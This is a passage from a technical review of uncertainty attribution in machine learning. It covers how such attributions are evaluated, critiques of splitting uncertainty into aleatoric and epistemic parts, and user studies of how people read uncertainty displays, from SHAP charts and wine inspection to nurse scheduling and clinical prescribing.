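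The usual remedy is to lock the features that people can't change. One of ElliCE's counterfactuals for the German credit data changed an applicant's age. After Turbal and colleagues locked age and asked for fewer changes, ElliCE produced the sensible suggestion of a smaller loan over a shorter period. Some people may still be unable to follow such advice. On Give Me Some Credit, Jabbari found a gap of 37 percentage points between applicants under 40 and older ones in how often a common change existed within a search limit of 5 standard deviations. Doubling the limit reduced the gap to 20 points. On COMPAS, doubling a smaller limit widened the gap between women and men from 7 points to 16.5, though many of these estimates are imprecise.

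Locking features works less well when the goal is to lower epistemic uncertainty. The gap between the two loan models depends only on tenure, so if tenure is locked, no change to income or debt will reduce it. A search that minimised total entropy would still suggest a higher or lower income, which would obscure this. A search that targeted the epistemic part would find no change to suggest, which is useful to know. The models lack repayment records for people with long tenure, which the lender can collect but the applicant can't.

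## Testing whether uncertainty attributions are right

A lender might collect more records of people with long job tenure because job tenure received a high uncertainty attribution. That decision relies on the attribution being right, which is hard to check because no dataset lists how much each feature actually contributed to a model's uncertainty. Researchers use indirect tests instead: they remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the uncertainty falls, give one feature an unusual value and see whether its score rises, or recompute the scores and see whether they stay the same.

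Schiller and colleagues brought such tests together in March 2026. They adapted to uncertainty four of the twelve desirable properties of explanations in the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They left out the other eight because these need users, depend on the application or raise conceptual problems. They also added a fifth property, conveyance, which is how reliably a known increase in uncertainty at a feature appears in that feature's uncertainty attribution.

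### Five properties

One of their networks predicts wine tasters' ratings from 11 measurements (the Wine Quality data), and the other recognises handwritten digits (MNIST). They made random variants of each network with Monte Carlo dropout, and separately with dropconnect, which they applied only to the last layer. They explained every variant's prediction and used the variance of each feature's score across variants as its uncertainty attribution. These variances are the diagonal of Bley and colleagues' covariance matrix. They repeated this across five folds of the data, with 100 test cases in each.

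They tested correctness, their name for faithfulness, by replacing features as Bley and colleagues did. The score was the area under the curve of remaining uncertainty. For consistency, they recomputed the attributions with new random seeds. For continuity, they altered each input slightly 50 times, kept the copies with a similar total variance, and recorded the largest relative change in the attribution scores. For compactness, they measured the entropy of the attribution scores, which is highest when every feature gets the same score. They measured conveyance by relative rank improvement and by similarity to a linear approximation.

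The table shows the results for Wine Quality with dropout.

| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Consistency, cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Consistency, rank correlation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Continuity (lower is better) | 24 | 26 | 26 | 4.5 | 510 |
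| Compactness (lower is better) | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Conveyance, rank improvement | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance, linear approximation (cosine) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The methods score almost the same on the correctness test. All five areas exceed 1, which suggests that replacing features often raised the variance instead of lowering it. Schiller and colleagues point out that a replacement can move the input outside the training data and so create new epistemic uncertainty. The areas were smaller with dropconnect, at 0.89 to 0.95. This doesn't show that its explanations are more accurate, because dropconnect produces a different variance to explain.

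### Noise that looks like uncertainty

SHAP and LIME give every feature nearly the same score. In the compactness row, both methods come close to the highest possible entropy for 11 features, $\ln 11\approx2.40$. This is why their scores barely change between runs by cosine similarity, even though the ranking of the features is almost random.

This is what explainer error would do, because the covariance method counts it as disagreement between members. If each member's score $a_i$ contains an independent error $e_i$, then

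$$\text{Var}(a_i+e_i)=\text{Var}(a_i)+\text{Var}(e_i)$$

In ensemble Q, whose members compute $x_1+3x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, the correct variances for $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1) are 0 and 4. If explainer error adds 50 to each, they become 50 and 54. A little more noise could reverse their order, and cosine similarity would barely detect the reversal, since it is 0.997 between (50, 54) and (54, 50). Madaan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of a feature's score and how much that score varies between runs (0.13 on average on diabetes data), so this noise can easily affect features that hardly matter.

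Using the row sums of the covariance matrix instead of the diagonal might help for sampled SHAP. The usual sampling scheme adds features one at a time in random order, so the scores add up to the correct total even in a short run, and an overestimate for one feature means an underestimate for others. These errors inflate the diagonal but should average out in the row sums. Schiller and colleagues tested only the diagonal.

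SHAP has the best continuity score in the table, but an explanation can score well on this test because it contains almost no information. Noise that is about equal for every feature stays about equal when the input changes, so the explanation is smooth.

### Four standard deviations out

Relative rank improvement tests conveyance by making one feature extreme. If the feature has rank $r$ before the change and $r'$ afterwards, with rank 1 for the highest uncertainty attribution, then

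$$\text{RRI}=\frac{r-r'}{r}$$

On the Wine Quality dataset, Schiller and colleagues set each feature in turn to four standard deviations above its training mean. A feature that moves from rank 4 to rank 1 scores $(4-1)/4=0.75$. The measure is asymmetric, because the reverse move scores −3.

Each feature is changed in turn, so the starting ranks run from 1 to 11, and the average of $1/r$ over these ranks is 0.2745. The average in the table would therefore be $1-0.2745=0.73$ if the changed feature always came first, −2.02 if it always came last, and about −0.65 if the ranks were random. So LRP and the gradient-based methods are almost at the maximum, SHAP is close to chance, and LIME is almost at the minimum.

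Chance can't explain LIME's result, since the changed feature must nearly always have come last. The cause may be that LIME gives little weight to altered inputs far from the original. Switching off a feature that is four standard deviations out produces such an input, so the fitted model may barely reflect the feature's effect. The feature's coefficient would then be near zero for every member, with almost no variance between them.

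The other methods' high scores are less impressive than they look. In a linear model with standardised features and a zero baseline, the variance of a feature's score is the feature's squared value times the variance of its weight. Moving the feature from 1 to 4 multiplies that variance by 16, so the feature will usually rank first if the ensemble members disagree about its weight at all.

The test also assumes that an extreme value makes the model more uncertain. In Q, moving $x_1$ from 1 to 4 leaves the variance at 4, all of it due to $x_2$. A correct attribution would keep $x_1$ in second place and score 0, while a wrong one that moved it to first place would score 0.5. A fairer test would first check that the ensemble's variance had risen.

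Success with extreme values also doesn't imply success with subtler gaps in the data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained models on white wines and checked whether the models' epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. Dropout scored 0.937, where 0.5 is chance. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, dropout scored 0.528. The red wines still had unusual combinations of features, and a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart scored 0.954. If dropout's uncertainty hardly responds to an unusual combination, a faithful attribution of that uncertainty won't reveal the combination either.

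On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image. Every method had a negative average, from −0.14 to −0.44. They suggest that either the attributions or the test could be at fault, and there are two reasons to suspect the test. First, the average can be negative even if most patches rose in rank, because falls count for more than rises. Second, gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If black is coded as zero and used as the baseline, turning a white pixel black sets its score to zero for every member, however uncertain the network becomes.

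### Agreement with a linear approximation

The second conveyance measure, uncertainty conveyance similarity, compares the attributions with a prediction of what they should be. It adapts the shortcut that Chiaburu and colleagues used to pass noise through an explanation. If dropout switches off units with probability $p$, unit $j$ has activation $a_j$, and $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which feature $i$'s score changes with that activation, the predicted uncertainty attribution is

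$$u_i\approx p(1-p)\sum_jJ_{ij}^2a_j^2$$

The measure is the cosine similarity or rank correlation between these values and the actual attributions.

With dropconnect on Wine Quality, the cosine similarity was about 0.99 for LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. This was almost inevitable because, as in Chiaburu and colleagues' own test, only the last layer's weights changed, and these methods' scores are linear in those weights. With dropout, which also affected earlier layers, the similarity fell to between 0.71 and 0.92. On MNIST, the similarity for gradient × input was 0.08 with dropout and 0.99 with dropconnect. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that large activations may make the approximation unreliable, so a low similarity can reflect an error in the approximation rather than in the attributions being tested.

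An explanation can score highly even if it attributes the uncertainty to the wrong feature. Suppose a faulty explainer swaps the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$. For Q, it would attribute a variance of 4 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, which is backwards. But the linear approximation uses the same explainer to calculate $J$, so it would contain the same swap, and the similarity would be perfect. The measure therefore tests whether an explanation responds linearly to noise in the model and how much explainer error it contains. This helps in deciding whether the fast approximation can replace many separate explanations, but it isn't a test of conveyance in the ordinary sense.

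Within each method, the two conveyance measures were almost uncorrelated across the wines, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.09. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures capture complementary aspects of conveyance. They seem more likely to measure different things, although the correlations would also be weak if scores were bunched near a maximum.

### When the tests disagree

Schiller and colleagues also checked the tests for consistency. On Wine Quality, every test except continuity ranked the attribution methods similarly from one case to the next, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.62, compared with 0.14 for continuity. But the cases with good explanations mostly differed from one attribution method to another, and for most tests the correlation between methods was below 0.5.

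A developer can therefore rely on these tests more safely when choosing a method than when judging whether one applicant's explanation is good. The results also may not carry over to other data. On the correctness test, the methods' results agreed strongly about which wines were easy to explain (0.82) but hardly at all about which digits were (0.04).

Schiller and colleagues sensibly recommend using several measures, but averaging them would be a mistake because SHAP's smoothness doesn't make up for a ranking that changes with the random seed. It would be better to require a repeatable ranking first, then use the other tests to compare the methods that pass.

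The most convincing check so far is Bley and colleagues' experiment with eyeglasses, because it used a known gap in the training data. Rank improvement can miss such a gap. In Q's training data, $x_2$ was always 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0, and moving it "four standard deviations out" leaves it at 0.

### A faithful score for a bad estimate

Suppose a lender trains one network on Q's data that learns to ignore $x_2$. Switching off some of the network's units produces variants that also ignore $x_2$, so Monte Carlo dropout shows no disagreement about that feature. An attribution that gives $x_2$ an uncertainty of zero is then faithful, repeatable and smooth, but it does not show that the data contain no information about $x_2$. None of the five properties detects this omission, because they all take the ensemble's uncertainty as given.

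The uncertainty measure can also mislead. Wimmer and colleagues consider a model that has learned nothing and so gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1. Splitting its entropy attributes 0.72 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 to epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part is mutual information, which measures disagreement between the candidate models, not lack of knowledge.

Mutual information also depends on where the predictions lie between 0 and 1. Two ensemble members that predict repayment probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits. If a higher income moves the predictions to 0.79 and 0.99, the mutual information rises to 0.09 bits. Attributing this increase to income would give it an epistemic score of 0.06 bits, even though the predictions are still 0.20 apart. The variance of the two probabilities, the measure preferred in *An Isotropic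 Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, is 0.01 in both cases.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) suggests that the choice of uncertainty measure should depend on the decision. Variance is the right measure under squared-error loss, and entropy is right under logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Under logarithmic loss, the difference between probabilities of 0.79 and 0.99 matters more than the difference between 0.40 and 0.60.

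The paper's larger criticism is that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. Mutual information, for example, is only an estimate of how much the entropy would fall with unlimited data. For the completely ignorant model, the estimate is 0.28 bits. Unlimited data would leave the entropy at 1 bit if the true probability is 0.5, but reduce it to zero if the true probability is 1. The estimate is right on average over the model's beliefs but can be far off for a particular group of applicants.

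The proposed alternative is to estimate how much a specified set of new data can be expected to reduce uncertainty. For the lender, the new data might be 200 more loans to people with long tenure. This estimate is closer to what the lender needs to know than a general epistemic score, but calculating it requires simulating the new loans with a model that may have little data on such people.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

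Wimmer and colleagues also tested the entropy split on real images. They increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, which should have made the aleatoric estimate rise towards a constant. In three of four combinations of dataset and method, the estimate instead started high and fell, so it partly measured lack of data. They then shrank the images until some were three pixels across. Accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimates mostly stayed very low.

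A larger test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from twelve methods on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. Their attributions could therefore easily highlight the same features, and a user would learn little about whether to collect more data. The researchers considered only part of this correlation unavoidable and blamed the rest on how the methods split total uncertainty.

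Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reply that the true quantities may be strongly correlated too, for instance if a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images. They used about fifty human labels for each of a set of small photographs to estimate the image's real ambiguity and the model's excess error over the best possible prediction. The correlation between the two was 0.87, so a high correlation between a method's estimates does not prove that the method has failed. But on two datasets where the true quantities differed, combining a method's two estimates brought the method only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-off than using the better estimate alone.

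de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, propose a better criterion than low correlation. Each estimate should follow its own kind of uncertainty and not respond to changes in the other. A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed for epistemic uncertainty but failed for aleatoric uncertainty. Training from scratch seems to matter. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and true aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

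Another response is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one output to predict reducible error and another to predict persistent disagreement about the label. This substantially lowered the correlation between the two outputs on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. An ordinary attribution method could then explain each output, though the reducible-error output would still be a learned guess about where the model is wrong.

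### Too few members

Some of the overlap comes from using small ensembles. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ensemble of $N$ members can't produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The two estimates constrain each other when the aleatoric estimate is at most $1/N$ bits, or 0.2 bits for the usual five members.

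Suppose four members of a five-member ensemble assign a probability of 1 to an applicant repaying, and the fifth assigns 0.90. The average is 0.98 and the total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two labels, no other five-member ensemble with the same total can have a larger epistemic part. With ten members, nine at 1 and one at 0.80, the total is the same but the epistemic part rises to 0.07 bits. So when a small ensemble has low total uncertainty, the decomposition will always attribute most of it to the aleatoric part, however little data the ensemble was trained on.

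Larger networks tend to be more confident, so this affects them more. In the experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Adding ensemble members raised the share, but Christensen and colleagues don't think ensemble size is the only cause.

### Benchmarks with known uncertainty

Many benchmarks judge an epistemic estimate by how well it serves another task, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods, using implementations from the software library *probly* (2026), and found that the choice of task largely determines which method looks best. On the photographs with fifty labels, the methods' ranking at identifying excess error had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking at detecting mildly unfamiliar images, and 0.04 for very unfamiliar ones. An uncertainty attribution therefore needs an estimate that suits the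 decision it will inform, because an estimate that is good at spotting an unfamiliar application may be poor at showing where the model's predictions could improve.

Wizgall and colleagues went further by creating data for which the correct uncertainty is known. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets, drew a random function from a known distribution and used it to generate the outcomes, with noise of a known size. They could then work out which functions were still plausible given the training data, and therefore how uncertain a learner should be at every input.

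Across the 17 methods compared with these correct values, rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best, one of them a version of the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the model's expected excess error, which also includes any systematic bias in the model's predictions.

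The two kinds of uncertainty overlapped less than earlier work had suggested. The true spread and the true noise had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation between dropout's two estimates was only 0.08 higher than the true correlation, and a deep ensemble's was slightly lower. Measured against expected excess error, however, the estimates' correlation was too high by 0.24 for dropout and 0.10 for the ensemble. All these tests used numerical outcomes, so classifiers may behave differently.

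The same datasets could provide the missing ground truth for attributions. Since the correct epistemic variance is known at every input, one could calculate its exact Shapley values and compare a method's uncertainty attributions with them. Running the method on the correct variance as well would show how much of any error came from the explanation and how much from the model's uncertainty estimate.

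## Whether people can read uncertainty from attributions and counterfactuals

Even a correct uncertainty attribution is of little use if the underwriter misreads it. For example, one of the lender's two models scores the applicant's ten years in the job at +0.20, and the other scores them at −0.04. A chart could show tenure as +0.08 ± 0.12, next to scores of −0.10 for income and −0.08 for debt, on which the models agree exactly.

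An underwriter who understands the display knows that long tenure might even count against this applicant. To judge how unsure the system is, the underwriter must also get from the ±0.12 on one feature to the two models' predictions of 0.62 and 0.38. Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart means recognising that the system is unsure because the lender has too few records of long tenure, not because such applicants are unpredictable. Deciding better means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

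### Reading the chart

People misread attribution charts even when the charts have no error bars. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, ran two experiments in which 546 people answered questions about a model's predictions of house prices. Each person used two of three common SHAP charts. The bar chart shows each feature's score. The waterfall plot shows the scores in sequence, from the average prediction to the model's prediction for that house. The force plot sets the positive and negative scores against each other along a single line.

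All participants in the first experiment had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that a typical participant using a bar chart would correctly answer 87% of questions about which features mattered most, 44% of questions about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and 49% of questions about how scores combine. Participants did surprisingly badly on two of the nine questions, which accounts for part of the drop. Overall, they did no better with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart, although the waterfall plot's design emphasises that the scores add up, and they tended to do worse with the force plot. Redesigning both plots for the second experiment made little difference. People who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly worse.

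Many of these participants got the direction of an effect wrong even when the chart showed it plainly. This gives little reason to expect that they would read error bars correctly, since the ±0.12 on the tenure score matters mainly because it leaves the direction of the effect in doubt.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, directly tested a display of uncertainty, though for forecasts, not attributions. Their 16 participants worked at a hospital, and 12 planned shifts as part of their job. They first saw two versions of forecasts of care demand and staff absences, in varying order. One showed only a line, and the other added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval and a button explaining that a wider band means a less certain forecast. They then saw a third version, which also let them compare the previous month's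 forecasts with what had happened. The table shows how well they picked out the right days, where 1 is a perfect answer.

| Question | Line only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the demand forecast most certain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
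| When is the absence forecast least certain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants could read the forecast but not its uncertainty. Many judged uncertainty by how high the band was instead of how wide it was, so they mistook a peak in the forecast for a peak in uncertainty. The written explanation didn't correct this. Someone who made the same mistake with the loan chart would think the model was least sure about income, because income has the longest bar.

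The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, although they identified the days that needed action about equally well with and without it. It is hard to judge whether this was a loss, because the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, which leaves no correct level of confidence to compare with. Confidence rose to 4.4 with the past forecasts, but everyone saw that version last and may have got used to the display. Rollwagen and colleagues also point out that in earlier studies, people understood prediction intervals without help and the intervals made them more confident, not less. The hospital study had 16 participants and tested one kind of band, so it is better evidence that professionals can misread such a display than of how often they would misread others.

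Some participants understood the band but saw no use for it. One asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty, while another would have scheduled spare staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain. Nine wanted the system to explain its forecasts, and one wondered why it could predict absences precisely on some days but not others, which is the question an uncertainty attribution is meant to answer.

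### Ranges around the scores

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) put ranges on the attribution scores. Participants played quality inspectors at a winery. A neural network rated each red wine from 0 to 100 using five chemical measurements, and the inspector had to accept the wine if its quality was above 50 and reject it otherwise. The measurements of alcohol and vinegar taint were imprecise. To see how much this affected the scores, the researchers drew many possible true values for each of these measurements and recalculated its LIME score every time.

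They compared four ways of presenting the scores. The plain version showed a bar and a number for each feature. The "show" version added a 90% range to each score, such as ±1.0. The "suppress" version changed the scores, by adding a penalty to LIME's usual fit:

$$\sum_z\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-w^\top z\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\sigma_j^2w_j^2$$

The first part is LIME's weighted error, where $f$ is the network and $w$ is the vector of weights in the linear approximation. In the second part, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the error in measuring feature $j$, so $\sigma_j^2w_j^2$ is the variance in the feature's score due to this error. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the scores of imprecise features more and shifts some of their credit to other features. In one example, the score for alcohol fell from 2.5 to 1.3, while the score for sulphur dioxide rose from 0.9 to 1.4. The fourth version suppressed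 the scores and showed the ranges that remained.

Suppression doesn't change the network, which still depends on alcohol as much as before. The researchers argue that the adjusted explanation stays closer to the original prediction when the measurements are noisy, and their simulations often supported this, especially where ordinary LIME fitted badly. But the adjusted explanation is a less accurate account of what the network relied on for this wine. The participants could at least compare the adjusted scores with the originals by moving the mouse over the chart.

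Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them students, as they used three of the four versions. Most understood that imprecise measurements led to imprecise scores. One thought the range around the wine's total score was a random estimate until she saw the ranges for the separate features and understood where it came from. This is the clearest benefit of the ranges in the study.

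Other interviewees counted the same uncertainty twice. One had already seen that the total score was uncertain by ±1.9. When he then saw the ranges for individual features, he widened his own estimate of the uncertainty, although those ranges were only a breakdown of the same ±1.9. A few others did the same. Another interviewee expected the ranges to add up to the total and was puzzled when they didn't. Independent errors combine through their squares, so ranges of ±1.5 and ±1.2 give

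$$\sqrt{1.5^2+1.2^2}\approx1.9$$

and not 2.7. An attribution of the variance would avoid this particular confusion because its scores do add up, but readers would then have to make sense of squared units.

People also used the ranges to support what they already thought. According to a table in the training materials, low vinegar taint improves a wine. For one wine with low taint, the system gave this feature a score of −0.1 ± 1.0. An interviewee who thought the score should be positive added the full point to her estimate of the wine's quality and believed this made the estimate more accurate. Her view of vinegar taint was reasonable, but the range was not evidence for it, because the true score was equally likely to be lower. Three other interviewees also used only one half of a range. Two used the bottom half to be cautious, and the third raised their estimate because a borderline wine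 might be above 50.

### A system that was never wrong

Wang, Zhang and Lim then ran the experiment online. They showed uncertainty as plain ± numbers because many people in a pilot couldn't learn to read small distribution curves. Of the 270 people who attempted the study, 147 passed a quiz about the task and the display and finished the study. The analysis covers 131 of them, who understood the basics better than the public would. Each participant used two of five versions, the four above and one with no attribution scores, and judged 15 wines with each.

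| Measure | Plain scores | Ranges shown | Suppressed | Suppressed, ranges shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per wine | 15.3 s | 18.3 s | No significant change | No significant change |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Trust (1 = slightly agree, 2 = agree) | 1.35 | No significant change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Participant's stated uncertainty, relative to the system's | 1.21 | No significant change | 0.97 | 1.06 |

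Showing people the ranges made them 19.7% slower and improved neither their decisions nor their trust. The paper lists improved trust from showing uncertainty among its contributions, but its results don't support this. Everyone in the experiment, including those given plain scores, could see how uncertain the measurements and the total score were, so the result concerns only the effect of adding uncertainty to the breakdown by feature. This is the relevant comparison for a lender that already displays the total uncertainty of each prediction, and the result gives it little reason to add ranges for each feature.

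In an exploratory analysis, Wang, Zhang and Lim divided participants by how well they said they tolerated uncertainty. When the ranges were visible, the more tolerant half's ratings differed from the system's by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the other half. The same display may therefore reassure some people and put others off, which an overall average can hide.

Suppressing the uncertainty raised trust and led to more correct decisions than showing it. The paper is inconsistent about whether suppression also beat the plain scores by a statistically significant margin. Either way, the experiment's design favoured suppression. The researchers had selected only wines that the system rated on the correct side of 50, although they kept telling participants that it could be wrong. Anyone who copied the system would have made 15 correct decisions out of 15, so any display that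 increased trust in it would appear to improve people's judgement.

The selection of wines also biased the experiment against the ranges. For 29 of the 30 wines, the system's range included 50, so a careful reader would have concluded that the wine could belong on either side. If borderline wines had been chosen at random, the system would have put some on the wrong side, and doubting it would sometimes have helped. The experiment therefore can't show whether ranges help people reject bad advice. Wang, Zhang and Lim expect that suppression would lead to misplaced trust when the system is wrong, but they left that test for later.

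Another limit is that the uncertainty came from the measurements, not the model. Like BayesLIME's intervals, the ranges describe one fixed model, so a wide range is a reason to measure again rather than to collect more training data.

The interview findings probably apply to epistemic uncertainty better than the online results do. People who count a range twice, or use only the half that suits them, would probably do so whatever the range measured. Whether the range improves decisions depends more on where the uncertainty comes from, because a winery inspector can have a doubtful sample measured again, while an underwriter can't produce missing loan records on the spot.

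### Predicting when a model will be unsure

People did much better in the experiment with CLUE, the method that looks for a small, realistic change that would make a model confident. Antorán and colleagues recruited graduate students in machine learning and gave each 18 questions, half about law-school grades and half about the COMPAS data on reoffending. Each question showed a case the model was uncertain about next to one it was certain about. The student then had to predict whether the model would be certain about a new case.

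The four groups of ten students differed only in where the certain case came from. The baselines were a case another person had picked as similar, a random case from the test data, and a case produced by following the gradient of the model's uncertainty.

| Source of the certain case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| Local gradient | 52.8% |

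Guessing would give about 50%. CLUE's lead of 20 percentage points over the next best method is large, and it is good evidence that a counterfactual can teach people something about when a model is unsure. This is probably because CLUE changes as little as it can, so the features that matter stand out, whereas two real people in the COMPAS data differ in many ways unrelated to the model's uncertainty. The gradient's poor result suggests that an explanation of uncertainty that misdescribes the model may be worse than an arbitrary example.

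The students were few and had technical training. They only had to predict whether the model's total uncertainty would be high, so they could succeed without knowing whether more data would reduce it. They did not have to make decisions about the people in the data. Their task is closer to that of a developer looking for a model's weaknesses than to that of an underwriter, who can read the current prediction's uncertainty off the screen.

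### Too little data or a hard choice

Clinicians say they would want different things from a system depending on why it is unsure. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians. They asked respondents to imagine an AI agent that prescribes drugs by itself but passes a case to them when its confidence is low. In the aleatoric scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour one. In the epistemic scenario, the agent had rarely seen patients like this one in its training data. The survey described both scenarios in plain words, without the technical terms.

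About 60% of respondents thought the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches, and another 10% saw minor differences. Respondents' preferences for what the screen should show also shifted.

| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

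The shift is large and broadly consistent with the rule from Zhu and colleagues, who would withhold an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. LaRocco and colleagues give another reason to withhold the recommendation. Doctors tend to defer to a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and this does the most harm when the system has no sound basis for a suggestion.

Still, fewer than half of the respondents chose abstention in the epistemic scenario, and over a third wanted the list of options there too. Some wrote that they wanted both. Wanting the list is reasonable, since seeing which drugs the system considered may help a doctor. The confidence values beside the drugs are harder to justify, because a system that has seen few similar patients can't estimate them reliably.

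These are stated preferences about imagined cases. Respondents didn't have to work out from a chart which kind of uncertainty was present, because the scenario included that information. They also didn't prescribe anything, so the survey can't show whether abstention leads to better prescriptions. Most of them came from a single university hospital system.

A direct test would show people cases with the same total uncertainty from different sources. It could use the two ensembles that both predict 0.50 for the refused applicant, since only one has members that disagree. Underwriters could see an attribution for each ensemble and choose between pricing the loan as an even bet and searching for more records. If their choices didn't differ between the two, the attributions would have failed to convey the distinction, even if their scores were accurate. None of the experiments described above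 included such a comparison.

The survey results also suggest two reasons to be careful about displaying uncertainty at all. First, respondents rated an agent that escalates cases based on uncalibrated confidence as less safe than one that never escalates (2.06 on a scale where 3 means equally safe). An agent with calibrated confidence scored 3.71. Second, when a doctor had reviewed and approved a prescription that then harmed the patient, respondents held the doctor slightly more responsible if the agent had reported low rather than high confidence. The difference was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the analysis was exploratory. But if a warning shifts responsibility to the person who sees it, that person should be able to understand it.

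### Following wrong advice

In a user study from August 2026, Wang, Duell and colleagues tested whether experts reject wrong predictions when they can see how uncertain the model is. They showed five medical experts images of blood cells, each with the model's classification and its egRUE uncertainty score. The score is based on how badly a decoder reconstructs the features that matter to the prediction. Each expert judged nine images: three where the model was right with low uncertainty, three where it was wrong with high uncertainty, and three where it was wrong with low uncertainty.

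The experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. They may well be right, but half of the wrong predictions came with a low uncertainty score, which encouraged the experts to agree. The total doesn't show how many of the 12 agreements were on those images. The study also had no comparison group without scores, so the scores might have reduced overreliance considerably and still left it at 40%.

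The experts then saw a map of the regions that contributed most to the uncertainty, and reported whether it had changed their confidence in the prediction. Of these experiments, only this one showed people an attribution of the model's own uncertainty. Confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong predictions with high uncertainty, as it should. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, confidence in the wrong prediction rose, and each time the expert explained that the map matched what they had found uncertain about the image.

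That reaction is understandable, because a system that is uncertain about the same details as an expert seems competent. But it resembles that of the interviewee who used a range to support her view of vinegar taint. In both cases, people checked the explanation against their own opinion and became more sure of something that the explanation gave them no reason to believe. The study also measured only reported confidence. The experts did not classify the cells again, so it can't show whether the maps would have reduced the 12 agreements. With five experts and no comparison with, say, a random map, the study is only a promising pilot.

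Explanations may also replace people's own checking. In a second part of the nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues showed participants six suggested changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. Participants accepted about as many changes with reasons (4.5) as without (4.4), but eye tracking showed that the reasons drew attention away from the plan itself, whose median share of viewing time fell from 71% to 64%. The researchers suspect that participants found the presence of a reason reassuring and didn't evaluate the reason itself. The reasons supported advice rather than explaining uncertainty, but an underwriter might treat an uncertainty attribution the same way.

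Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, ran a larger experiment with the comparison groups that the blood-cell study lacked. Their 272 participants judged whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000. A random forest advised four of the five groups, and the researchers picked the cases so that the forest was right exactly 80% of the time. The groups differed in what they learned about its reliability.

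| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice, and a statement that it is 80% accurate overall | 79.6% |
| Advice, with the model's confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Advice, with overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

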